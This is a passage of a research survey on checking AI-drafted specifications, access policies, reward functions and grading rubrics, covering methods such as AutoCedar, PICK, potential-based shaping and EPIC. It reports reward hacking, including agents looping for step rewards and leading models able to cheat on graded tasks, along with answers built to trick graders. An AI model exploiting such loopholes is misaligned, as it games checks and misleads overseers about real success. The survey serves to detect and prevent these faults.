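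1. A model proposes a vocabulary, such as tracks, albums and the members of a band. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves each item.
2. The model works out how the sentences fit together. For example, "the producer may also download" could give the producer a separate right, or restrict downloads to band members who are producers. If the text doesn't say whether a list of permissions is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.
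3. The model writes a short formal condition for each sentence. Automatic checks reject any condition that allows no request or every request. The reviewer then compares the rest, in plain English, with the original sentences.
4. AutoCedar combines the approved conditions into floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. These form the target, which the model can no longer change.
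5. The model drafts the policy, and a solver compares it with the target. If the draft fails, the model receives a counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy.

For each kind of request, write L for everything the floors require, U for everything the ceilings permit, and P for what the policy allows. The solver checks that:

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. If the first part fails, the policy is too strong for the target, and if the second part fails, it is too weak. When the list of permissions is complete, L = U and the policy must match the target exactly. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from the album example as a test, the solver returned a case in which the producer downloads a track under embargo, with an instruction to tighten the policy.

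Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 written requirements for which they had a correct reference policy. AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the reference in 178 cases (89.0 percent). When the same model drafted policies directly, 132 were equivalent (66.0 percent). The difference was larger on requirements documents for course registration, conference reviewing and health records, where each method also had to create its own vocabulary. Of 316 access requests, AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. With direct drafting, the vocabulary could express 253, and the policies decided 109 of those correctly.

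AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases, and all 197 policies met their targets, but 19 didn't match the reference because their targets were wrong. In 16, the target required the policy to allow requests that the reference denies. In two, it ruled out requests that the reference allows, and in one it did both. Meeting a given target seems to be easier than getting the target right. In a separate test, two models each produced a satisfactory policy for all 221 tasks that came with a target.

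The 200 requirements were clearer than most real ones, because the researchers had a model write them from structured rules. They also haven't yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers. A reviewer could easily miss some mistakes in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary gives each user a role such as "band member" without recording which band, members of any band can download the album. Every later step uses the same vocabulary, so no later check can find the error.

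### The regress objection

AutoCedar's 19 failures illustrate a general objection to checking a specification against intent:

1. A specification has an error wherever it departs from the intent.
2. No program has direct access to the intent, so it must compare the specification with a second statement of it, such as examples, another draft or a target.
3. The second statement may also depart from the intent.
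4. If both statements depart from it in the same way, the comparison finds nothing.
5. This is especially likely if the same model wrote both.

Therefore, a successful comparison can't establish that a specification is faithful. Checking the second statement would require a third, which might be wrong too.

Researchers who evaluate these methods face the same problem. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether an agent followed its instructions. A language model extracts simple facts, such as the date a flight arrives and the date a hotel booking starts, and a solver checks them against the rules. The researchers measured the system's accuracy against a majority vote among three leading models, each of which judged every case three times. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with that vote, and if the three models share a mistake,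 a system that avoids it is marked wrong.

A comparison cannot prove that a specification is faithful to what its author meant, but it can find errors, because when two statements differ, at least one of them is wrong. How many errors it finds depends on how good the second statement is and how often both statements contain the same mistake.

One reply is that examples are easier to judge than rules. A shop manager who can't read Cedar can still say whether a particular customer should get a refund. The regress ends when a person judges a case directly instead of writing another general statement that someone has to check. A solver can make this more efficient by choosing cases on which two drafts differ.

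This reply is strongest for ordinary cases. When a bank's policy limits the amount "transferred" in 12 hours, an employee may not know whether failed attempts count, because the bank has never decided. The example is useful because it reveals that the intent is unsettled, but it gives the checker no label. A person also can't judge cases that nobody thinks to show them.

The other reply is that independent errors rarely coincide. If two drafts are each wrong on 10 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 percent. Whether this helps depends on how independent language models' errors are.

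### Whether drafts share errors

Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times on all 581 problems. It wrote at least one correct specification for 439 of them, so all three drafts failed on 142. They also compared one draft each from GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and all three failed on 95. If the failures had been independent, multiplying the failure rates would give much smaller numbers:

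| Three drafts from | All three expected to fail | All three failed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 47 | 142 |
| Three companies' models | 27 | 95 |

Some problems are hard for every model, and two drafts can fail on the same problem in different ways. A solver would still report a difference between such drafts, so these figures are an upper limit on how often errors could be identical.

GPT-5.3-Codex's first set of drafts failed on 245 problems. In 103 of these (42 percent), at least one of its two later drafts was correct and so must have differed from the first, which means a comparison would have caught at least these failures. Comparing the first draft with drafts from the other two companies' models instead would have caught at least 150 (61 percent), partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate. Using different companies' models therefore seems better than asking one model again,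 but both figures are far below what they would be if the drafts' errors were independent.

Taking a vote among drafts is less effective than looking for differences between them. The scores of the three GPT-5.3-Codex runs imply that at least two drafts were correct on about 60 percent of the problems, only slightly more than the 57 percent for an average single run. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for exam-style questions. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5 percent), although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

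Other studies of such questions also found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors on difficult science questions, but it had only 46 questions to compare, and its main result wasn't statistically significant.

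Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often two models would make the same mistake in a specification. Each question has only a few wrong answers, so two models will sometimes pick the same one by chance, whereas a specification can be wrong in many more ways. However, two models can easily leave out the same condition.

One of the Codeforces problems gives the program a set of rectangles and guarantees that all but one of them have a point in common. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote preconditions that checked each rectangle's coordinates but omitted this guarantee. A solver comparing the two drafts would have found no difference on that point. The omission was discovered because a contestant had once submitted three rectangles that didn't touch, and the site had rejected them as invalid.

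## What people catch when they review a formal specification

When several models make the same mistake, the person who approves the specification has the last chance to notice it. Most systems for drafting specifications rely on this review, but researchers have rarely tested how well people do it.

### Approving a specification by reading it

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, and found that none had tested this on anyone. Siu and colleagues therefore recruited 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, to review constraints for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The robot wins if it brings a flag home while avoiding its stationary opponents.

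Each participant reviewed 30 cases. A case consisted of a starting position and a set of constraints in signal temporal logic, which can also express distances and time limits. There were three possible answers:

- Every route that meets the constraints wins.
- Some route that meets the constraints loses.
- No route can meet the constraints.

Participants got 45 percent right on average, which Siu described to MIT News as "quite terrible". Half of the specifications were valid, meaning that every route they permitted led to a win, so someone who approved all of them without reading them would have scored about 50 percent.

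Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore probably not the main difficulty, and a plain-language version can make a review feel easier without making it more reliable.

People were also too willing to approve. They usually approved valid specifications, but they also usually approved those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they found one winning route. For example, the constraints might require the robot to fetch the flag but not to avoid an opponent standing halfway. A reviewer who stops after picturing a route around the opponent would approve them, even though they also allow a route straight into it. A reviewer of refund rules can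 make the same mistake by checking only that a deserving customer gets a refund.

People who knew more about formal methods scored only somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28). The 13 who knew the most were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so an expert's confidence is little reason to trust their approval of a specification.

A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to make reviewers think harder. In two of the three groups, participants had to draw three winning routes that met a specification before approving it, or one losing route that met it before rejecting it. One of these groups also had a program that checked whether each route met the specification.

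| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Only read the specification | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes and had them checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and guessing would have scored 50 percent because there were two possible answers. Drawing routes didn't significantly change people's average confidence either, and no group was significantly more confident when it was right. Without the checking program, 34 percent of the routes people drew broke the specification. People who approved an invalid specification had often drawn routes that met it. This fits Siu and colleagues' explanation, since a few good examples can't show that a specification excludes bad ones.

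### A formula that is easy to misread

Suppose a shop wants its agent to issue exactly one refund for each approved return. A model drafts this formula in temporal logic, in which F and G have the same meanings as before and X means "at the next moment":

F(refund and X(G(not refund)))

In English, this says that at some moment the agent issues a refund, and from the next moment on it never issues another. That sounds like exactly one refund. Here are three possible returns:

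| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return A | – | Refund | – | – |
| Return B | Refund | – | Refund | – |
| Return C | – | – | – | – |

The formula correctly accepts A and rejects C, but it also accepts B, in which the customer gets two refunds. It only requires that some moment has a refund with none after it, and moment 3 meets that condition. Nothing in the formula rules out earlier refunds, so the agent could issue a hundred as long as it eventually stopped. The correct version adds a condition about the time before the refund:

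(not refund) U (refund and X(G(not refund)))

The U stands for "until". It requires that there be no refund before the one described on the right.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues asked people to write a formula for a light that is on exactly once, and 14 made this mistake (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*). Four of the 14 were at a research symposium on temporal logic, where probably only about ten people saw the question. In an earlier study, *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues found the same mistake among students and researchers, and the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

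People also misread "until". In everyday English, "no refund until a manager approves" can hold even if the manager never approves, but in temporal logic, "(not refund) U approval" requires the approval to come eventually, so a return that the manager turns down breaks the rule even if the agent pays nothing. About half the students in one of the 2022 surveys missed this requirement, as did 9 of the 11 students who talked through their answers in another.

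Both studies compared how often people went wrong when describing a formula in English and when writing one:

| Group | Wrong when describing | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 24 people from the symposium | 20% | 34% |

This seems to favour having a model write the formula and a person review it, because people make fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them. But these formulas had only a few symbols each, and people still misdescribed about one in five. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, adds that models may have learned the same misconceptions from formulas that people wrote. A reviewer who shares the model's misconception will miss the resulting error.

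Familiar words can mislead even trained readers. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments with Z, another specification language, in which computer scientists reasoned less strictly when a formula referred to real things. Names such as "refund" and "approval" make a specification easier to read, but they can also lead a reviewer to assume that it matches what a sensible shop would want.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

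Prasad and colleagues built a program, PICK, that lets people judge examples like return B instead of reading formulas. It works as follows:

1. A language model drafts several candidate specifications from a description, usually about four.
2. PICK groups the candidates that are equivalent, then looks for cases that the remaining ones treat differently.
3. The user sees two cases at a time and accepts or rejects each one, or marks it "unsure".
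4. A candidate that disagrees with two of the user's answers drops out. The process ends when one candidate with enough support is left, or none.

If the two refund formulas were among the candidates, return B would separate them, because only the faulty one accepts it.

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on three small access policies, with 50 people in each group. Everyone received a description of the policy in English. One group chose directly from a list containing the correct policy and three altered versions, while the others judged example requests. The share who ended up with the correct policy was:

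| Policy | Chose from the list | Judged examples, policies visible | Judged examples, policies hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Network equipment | 46% | 60% | 64% |

For accounting documents, the improvement was statistically significant in both groups. For student grades, it was significant only in the group that could see the policies, and for network equipment it was significant in neither group. Seeing the policies made no significant difference to people who judged examples.

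People who judged examples also failed in a safer way. They were two to four times as likely as the others to reject every candidate, which leaves a company with no policy instead of a wrong one. Prasad and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant.

PICK also helped people notice when every candidate was wrong. In a separate experiment, people needed a regular expression (a pattern that a program uses to recognise text) for valid dates, but none of the candidates was correct. Of those who read the candidates, 26 percent realised this, compared with 66 to 70 percent of those who judged examples. Thirteen of the people who only read the candidates used regular expressions regularly, and none of these 13 solved both this problem and the other hard one.

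People recruited online, who were not assumed to know temporal logic, found the right formula 56 percent of the time with PICK on three temporal logic problems. Greenman and colleagues' trained participants had found it 43 to 44 percent of the time on the same problems. But the trained participants had to write their formulas, while PICK's users only had to narrow down a list that always contained the right one.

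People had to judge a manageable number of cases. Those who reached the right formula typically judged 8 cases when there were 3 candidate formulas, 16 when there were 7, and 14 when there were 9. Larger policies don't make each case harder to read, because a request still consists of a person, an action and a resource.

Tests can do the same job when people review code. TiCoder, a system described in *Intent Formalization* (2026), looks for inputs on which different drafts of a program give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. They also found the work less demanding. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) suggests that this was partly because they had fewer suggestions to evaluate and partly because tests gave them something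 concrete to reason about.

These methods depend on the user's answers, which can be wrong. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that can search millions of formulas by asking a user to label what a delivery robot does. Each answer eliminates every formula that conflicts with it, so one mistaken answer could eliminate the right formula. An early version of PICK also eliminated a candidate after one conflicting answer, which left many people with no candidates. This happened to fewer people after Prasad and colleagues changed PICK to require two conflicting answers.

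Even with examples, about a third of participants failed to find the right access policy. The participants were paid little and judged someone else's policy from a short description, so a policy's owner might do better. None of these experiments tested people on a policy with hundreds of rules.

### What to ask a person for

Solvers are better suited than people to comparing hundreds of rules. Reading the rules was the most common check in O'Leary's survey, but in the SAIC experiment, trained people working by hand found only about a third of the planted errors.

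Only people can settle what the specification should mean. They have to decide, for instance, whether the bank's limit covers failed transfers, and they have to declare which combinations of facts are impossible. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a pattern for the countries of North America. Whether it should include the Caribbean depends on what the user wants, so a better model wouldn't remove the need to ask.

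Examples can help people make such decisions as well as express them. In the *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) user study, participants who labelled varied examples found it easier to explain the limits of their own policies. One said that seeing realistic criticism helped them set a standard for how much to accept. This evidence comes from comments and observation, so it doesn't show how much the policies improved.

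A system can also ask questions before it drafts anything. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated developer answered such questions, so the results can't show whether real people would understand the questions or know the answers.

People can still find errors by reading short specifications one at a time. In *AuXSpec* (2026), human reviewers found confirmed errors in 21 of 300 reference problems, and an attempted mathematical proof exposed an error in one more. Of the 14 problems with errors in the specification itself, only 3 had errors that both methods found. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) concludes that people should identify the errors in a model's specification and the model should repair them.

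### How false alarms change the work

Checkers give reviewers a list of possible errors, and someone has to decide which are real. Suppose one checker makes 200 reports, of which 5 percent are real errors, and another makes 15 reports, of which 40 percent are real. Suppose also that a reviewer spends six minutes on each report and judges 80 percent of them correctly, whether or not the error is real. All these numbers are invented:

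| | 200 reports | 15 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors on the list | 10 | 6 |
| Time to review the list | 20 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Time per real error on the list | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Real errors the reviewer recognises | 8 | About 5 |
| Harmless rules the reviewer "repairs" | 38 | About 2 |

With the long list, the reviewer makes about three more real repairs but spends 18.5 more hours and makes 36 more changes to rules that were fine. If one in ten needless changes breaks a rule, the reviewer using the long list introduces about four new errors while fixing eight, compared with an expected 0.2 new errors using the short list.

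The reviewer is also likely to become less careful over 200 reports. Someone who dismissed every report would be right 95 percent of the time but miss every real error. Prasad and colleagues warn that people asked to approve complicated output will do so without thinking, as they already do with security and medical alerts. If boredom made the reviewer recognise fewer than 48 percent of real errors instead of 80 percent, the long list would lead to fewer real repairs than the short one.

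A company might still choose the long list if one missed error could cost more than several days of work. It could attach a witness to each report so that the reviewer judges a concrete case instead of comparing rules. If that reduced the time per report from six minutes to one, the long list would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

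## Checking reward functions

A reward function is usually a sum of terms, and training favours whichever behaviour earns the largest total. Numbers always have a sum, so a reward function can't contradict itself or fail to give an answer. Faults that would appear as anomalies in a rule set produce wrong totals instead.

### The anomalies as arithmetic

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes, and its reward is minus the total cost of the route:

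| Route | Time | Hazard | Total | Total if time counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The robot should take B. But if the draft includes time twice, perhaps once as "duration" and once as "delay", A will have the lower total. This happens because duplicating a term doubles its weight, unlike duplicating a rule, which changes no outcome. Duplicating every term would be harmless, because the totals would be 14 and 12 and the routes would stay in the same order.

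Partial overlaps are harder to repair than exact copies. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both penalise damage to the car, but the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers wear, so deleting either would leave injuries or wear unpenalised. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into parts and removing the part for damage to the car.

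One route is better on time and the other on hazard, and the weights determine which one wins without making that choice explicit. Halving the weight on hazard makes A the winner, with a score of 5 against 5.5, and a checker would find no contradiction.

A default value for missing data can distort a reward function. Suppose the hazard map doesn't cover route A, and the code returns a penalty of 0 when data is missing. Route A then has a total penalty of only 3 and ranks first, because zero is the lowest possible hazard penalty. A reward function can also omit a whole term. Knox and colleagues describe a reward for making progress that ignores passengers' comfort, which may teach a car to accelerate and brake hard.

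### Loops that pay

A circular dependency in a rule set can stop rules from ever firing. The equivalent in a reward function is a loop of actions that earns more reward each time the agent repeats it. In a well-known case from the 1990s, a simulated cyclist that earned reward for moving towards its goal learned to ride in circles.

Most training methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot earns 5 for finishing at once. It can also earn 1 at a checkpoint, step away and come back, which pays 1 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on:

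1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + ... = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The robot gets more reward by never finishing. A designer who compared the reward of 1 for a single checkpoint with the reward of 5 for finishing would not notice the problem.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in such bonuses to their mathematical form. In their alternative, potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns:

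F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Add up these bonuses over T moves, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + ... = γ^T Φ(sT) − Φ(s0)

The γΦ(s1) in one bracket cancels the −γΦ(s1) from the next, and so on, so only the first and last terms remain. The starting potential Φ(s0) is the same whatever the robot does. The last term shrinks to zero as T grows, and if the task can finish, the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. The bonuses therefore can't change which behaviour is best.

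In the checkpoint example, if the checkpoint has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0, arriving earns a reward of 0.9. Leaving one step later earns a reward of −1, which is discounted to −0.9. These cancel, so the loop now earns nothing, and finishing for 5 is the best choice.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change without this form, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make the trained behaviour worse unless the designer knows more about the task. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has nevertheless relied on simpler bonuses without this guarantee. Knox and colleagues found bonuses for particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, in 13 of 19 papers on self-driving cars. They examined eight of the 13 closely, and none of the eight discussed whether its bonuses could make the trained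 behaviour worse.

### Ranking a few outcomes

Knox and colleagues proposed eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. One tests whether the function ranks two car journeys as people would, because people can often say which journey is better but find it hard to put a number on either. Failing any of four checks means that the reward function has a fault: unsafe bonuses, rankings that people would reject, too much tolerance of risk, or loopholes that an agent can learn. The other four checks give warnings, for example about missing or overlapping terms.

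Anyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that crashes halfway to its destination, but of the nine reward functions for which the total reward could be calculated in both cases, seven gave the crash a higher score.

A reward function can pass this test and still accept far too much risk. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example in which a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Driving and staying parked are equally good when the probability of success, p, satisfies:

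10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, so the reward function favours driving even if the car crashes on one trip in ten. Knox and colleagues converted such break-even points into kilometres per crash. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions favours driving when the car crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, and they didn't think real-world standards should apply to it.

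A heavy penalty for crashes could teach a car that is just learning to drive never to move. Knox and colleagues say the designer can avoid this by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car's driving improves, or by starting with a car that already drives fairly well.

Muslimani and colleagues turn such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of outcomes, and a program checks how the reward function orders the same pairs:

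score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y counts those that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a person prefers a parked car to one that crashes on one trip in ten. With success and a certain crash, that makes four outcomes and six pairs. The reward function above reverses the person's preference between the parked car and the risky one but agrees on the other five pairs, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

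The score can be computed without a correct reward function for comparison, and potential-based shaping doesn't affect it as long as the outcomes share the same starting conditions. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested it with 11 practitioners who set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts if the designer had seen the score, and in 20 percent if not. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because each group had only five or six people. The result is still notable because both groups could see the reward for every clip and could have counted the disagreements themselves.

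A perfect score covers only the outcomes that someone ranked. If no clip shows the robot circling a checkpoint, the score won't reveal the loop. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the sanity checks. Checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving, and the review found no comprehensive framework for doing it automatically.

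### Measuring the distance to another reward function

Solvers can compare two versions of a policy, and similar comparisons exist for reward functions. Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't show whether they lead to the same decisions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the decisions, and two functions with tiny values can be almost equal yet rank all outcomes in opposite orders.

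Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, deal with this in two steps. Their measure, EPIC, first replaces each reward function R with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action, and the average is over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. Any potential-based bonus cancels out. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions across many moves, which removes differences of scale:

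distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent reward functions have a distance of 0. If a robot's reward function is missing its minus sign, its distance from the correct version is 1, the largest possible.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent loses if it trains on one reward function and is judged by the other, but their proof covers only agents that have learned the best possible behaviour. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that EPIC gives no such limit for agents in general. It introduces a family of measures that does, and a STARC distance of 0 means that both functions rank all possible behaviours identically. However, calculating a STARC distance, unlike an EPIC distance, requires knowing how actions change the environment.

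Both measures need a second reward function as a reference, and a correct one is rarely available outside benchmarks. A developer who has only tidied up reward code can use the old version as the reference. For a new draft, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward functions from different methods or data, reasoning that a large cluster of similar ones is more likely to be right. This argument is weaker for language models, because their drafts often share errors.

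### Checks on the code

Some faults can be detected without a reference or a ranking. If the robot's software starts reporting time in seconds instead of minutes, the combined penalty for time and hazard is 180 + 4 on route A and 300 + 1 on route B, so hazard hardly affects the total. A program can catch this if every quantity has a declared unit and every weight has a declared conversion.

A range check calculates the most that each term can contribute over a whole task. Without discounting, even a bonus of 0.02 per step adds up to more than a reward of 1 for finishing if the task lasts more than 50 steps.

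A dead-term check looks for terms that never vary in recorded runs. For example, the hazard penalty might always be zero because nothing fills in the map. Like a rule that never fires, such a term isn't always a mistake. A collision penalty will be zero in every run without a collision, so the developer has to check whether the term could ever apply.

### Reward machines

Designers can also make most of the checks for rule sets possible again by writing the reward as a reward machine, which tracks an agent's progress and rewards it for moving between stages. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines a reward machine as having a set of states, including a start, an accepting state and a rejecting state, and a list of facts that can be true or false. One function takes the current state and the facts that are true, and returns the next state. Another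 gives the reward for each transition.

Suppose a draft for a robot that must fetch a key contains these transitions:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Picks up the key | Has key | 0.2 |
| Has key | Drops the key | No key | 0 |
| Has key | Reaches the goal | Finished | 1 |

A search of the graph, like the one that finds circular rules, shows that the robot can earn 0.2 repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up. A solver can find a gap, because the table doesn't cover a robot that reaches the goal without the key. It can also find a conflict, because the table gives two next states for a robot that drops the key at the moment it reaches the goal. A state that no path reaches corresponds to a rule that can't fire.

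*ARM-FM* (2025) uses language models to draft reward machines too. The checks assume that the facts given to the machine are right. If "has key" becomes true whenever the robot stands beside the key, the machine will pass every check and reward the wrong behavior.

### Reward code that models draft

Eureka and Text2Reward, the early systems for drafting reward code, revealed little about why drafts fail. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treat drafting as a debugging problem. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write extra rewards for small puzzles in which an agent otherwise earns something only at the end. In one version, the model could revise its draft up to three times after seeing the results of a short training run. The agents' success rates on four of the puzzles were:

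| Puzzle | No extra reward | One draft | Revised drafts | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (large) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did better without the model's help. Wang and colleagues found two common faults. In "reward flooding", small rewards for every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One draft for DoorKey gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, solving the puzzle about 5 percent of the time. In the other, the draft used the software incorrectly, for instance by using the wrong number for an action or reading a field that the documentation didn't mention.

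Every draft ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment, which caught syntax errors and crashes. A separate check tested for undocumented fields and invalid actions. Once the prompt described the software fully, every accepted draft passed, so better documentation seems to prevent this kind of fault. With the fuller prompt, first drafts by the stronger Claude Opus 5 led to success rates of 91 percent on DoorKey and 84 percent on KeyCorridor. Revision raised both to 99.9 percent, but neither improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

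### Rubrics and graders

When the agent's output is text, the reward often comes from a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. In the version that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses, the reward is:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all positive weights

A duplicated criterion distorts this reward just as a duplicated term distorts a route's cost. In an example from *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a patient asks how to store insulin. The rubric awards 10 points for the right temperatures and storage times, and 7 for a warning about sunlight and heat. An answer with only the temperatures and times scores 10/17, or 0.59, and one with only the warning scores 0.41. If a model adds a second criterion about sunlight, also worth 7, the scores become 0.42 and 0.58, so the less useful answer scores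 higher.

Guan and colleagues counted such errors. In their system, Qwen3-8B, a small model, drafts new criteria while it trains on them, and a frozen copy of the original model rejects those it considers invalid. Three annotators examined the criteria that remained for 20 medical questions at the end of training, with and without this check:

| Fault | Without the check (192 criteria) | With the check (157 criteria) |
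|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with medical facts | 30 | 4 |
| Duplicates another criterion | 15 | 2 |
| Demands an irrelevant style | 10 | 2 |
| Rewards length | 10 | 0 |
| Impossible to measure | 5 | 0 |
| Trivial | 5 | 0 |
| All faults | 75 (39%) | 8 (5%) |

The faults hurt performance on one medical benchmark, where the model scored 49.3 before training, 53.8 after training with the check and 47.8 after training without it. Faults also accumulated without the check, and the invalid share had reached 12 percent after the first of four passes through the data.

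*C2* (2026) reports a similar count for 80 rubrics that Qwen3-8B drafted for comparing two answers. The researchers, who didn't know which model had written each rubric, found no errors in 28. They judged that 27 were ambiguous, 21 contained irrelevant criteria, 17 left out a key requirement, 10 demanded too much and 3 contradicted themselves. Training the model to write better rubrics raised the number without errors to 42, but the number that demanded too much rose to 15.

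Larger models probably make fewer of these errors. In both counts, though, most of the faults concern meaning. Duplicates made up a fifth of the invalid criteria in the medical audit, and contradictions were rare in the other count, so a checker that looked only for the old anomalies would miss most of the faults.

Omissions are especially dangerous because training reinforces whatever scores well. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes poor answers that earned full marks because a drafted rubric lacked a factual check or defined a criterion too loosely. Developers can look for such loopholes before training by testing the rubric on deliberately bad answers. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system that generates answers designed to satisfy the current rubric and turns each defect it finds in them into a new criterion. The system also removes criteria that weak or evasive answers can meet. *Reinforcement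 Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tests a grader on 1,000 bad answers, 250 each of four kinds: answers with no conclusion, irrelevant answers, plausible but wrong answers, and answers designed to trick the grader.

Programs that grade code or an agent's work have loopholes too. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an audit in which leading models, given only the task description, could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit which found that 25 to 28.5 percent of the coding tasks it examined accepted at least one wrong solution. These figures cover published graders regardless of who wrote them, so they aren't error rates for model-drafted graders.

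Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, and other work has found that training tolerates up to 15 percent random errors with little loss. Random errors average out because they don't consistently favour any behaviour, but a loophole rewards an agent every time the agent uses it. In one study, making half of the graders too lenient lowered the trained model's true ability by 7 points. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* doesn't examine which errors cause which results, so it gives little reason to ignore a known loophole.

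### Selecting rewards by training on them

Many systems skip these inspections and instead train an agent on each draft, measure how well it does and keep the best draft. This catches a wide range of faults, including code that crashes, a missing minus sign, bonuses too small to matter and reward loops that the agent discovers. When Wang and colleagues kept the best of three drafts for DoorKey, the success rate rose from 58.3 to 92.3 percent. Their score was sound because the game itself records whether the agent reached the goal.

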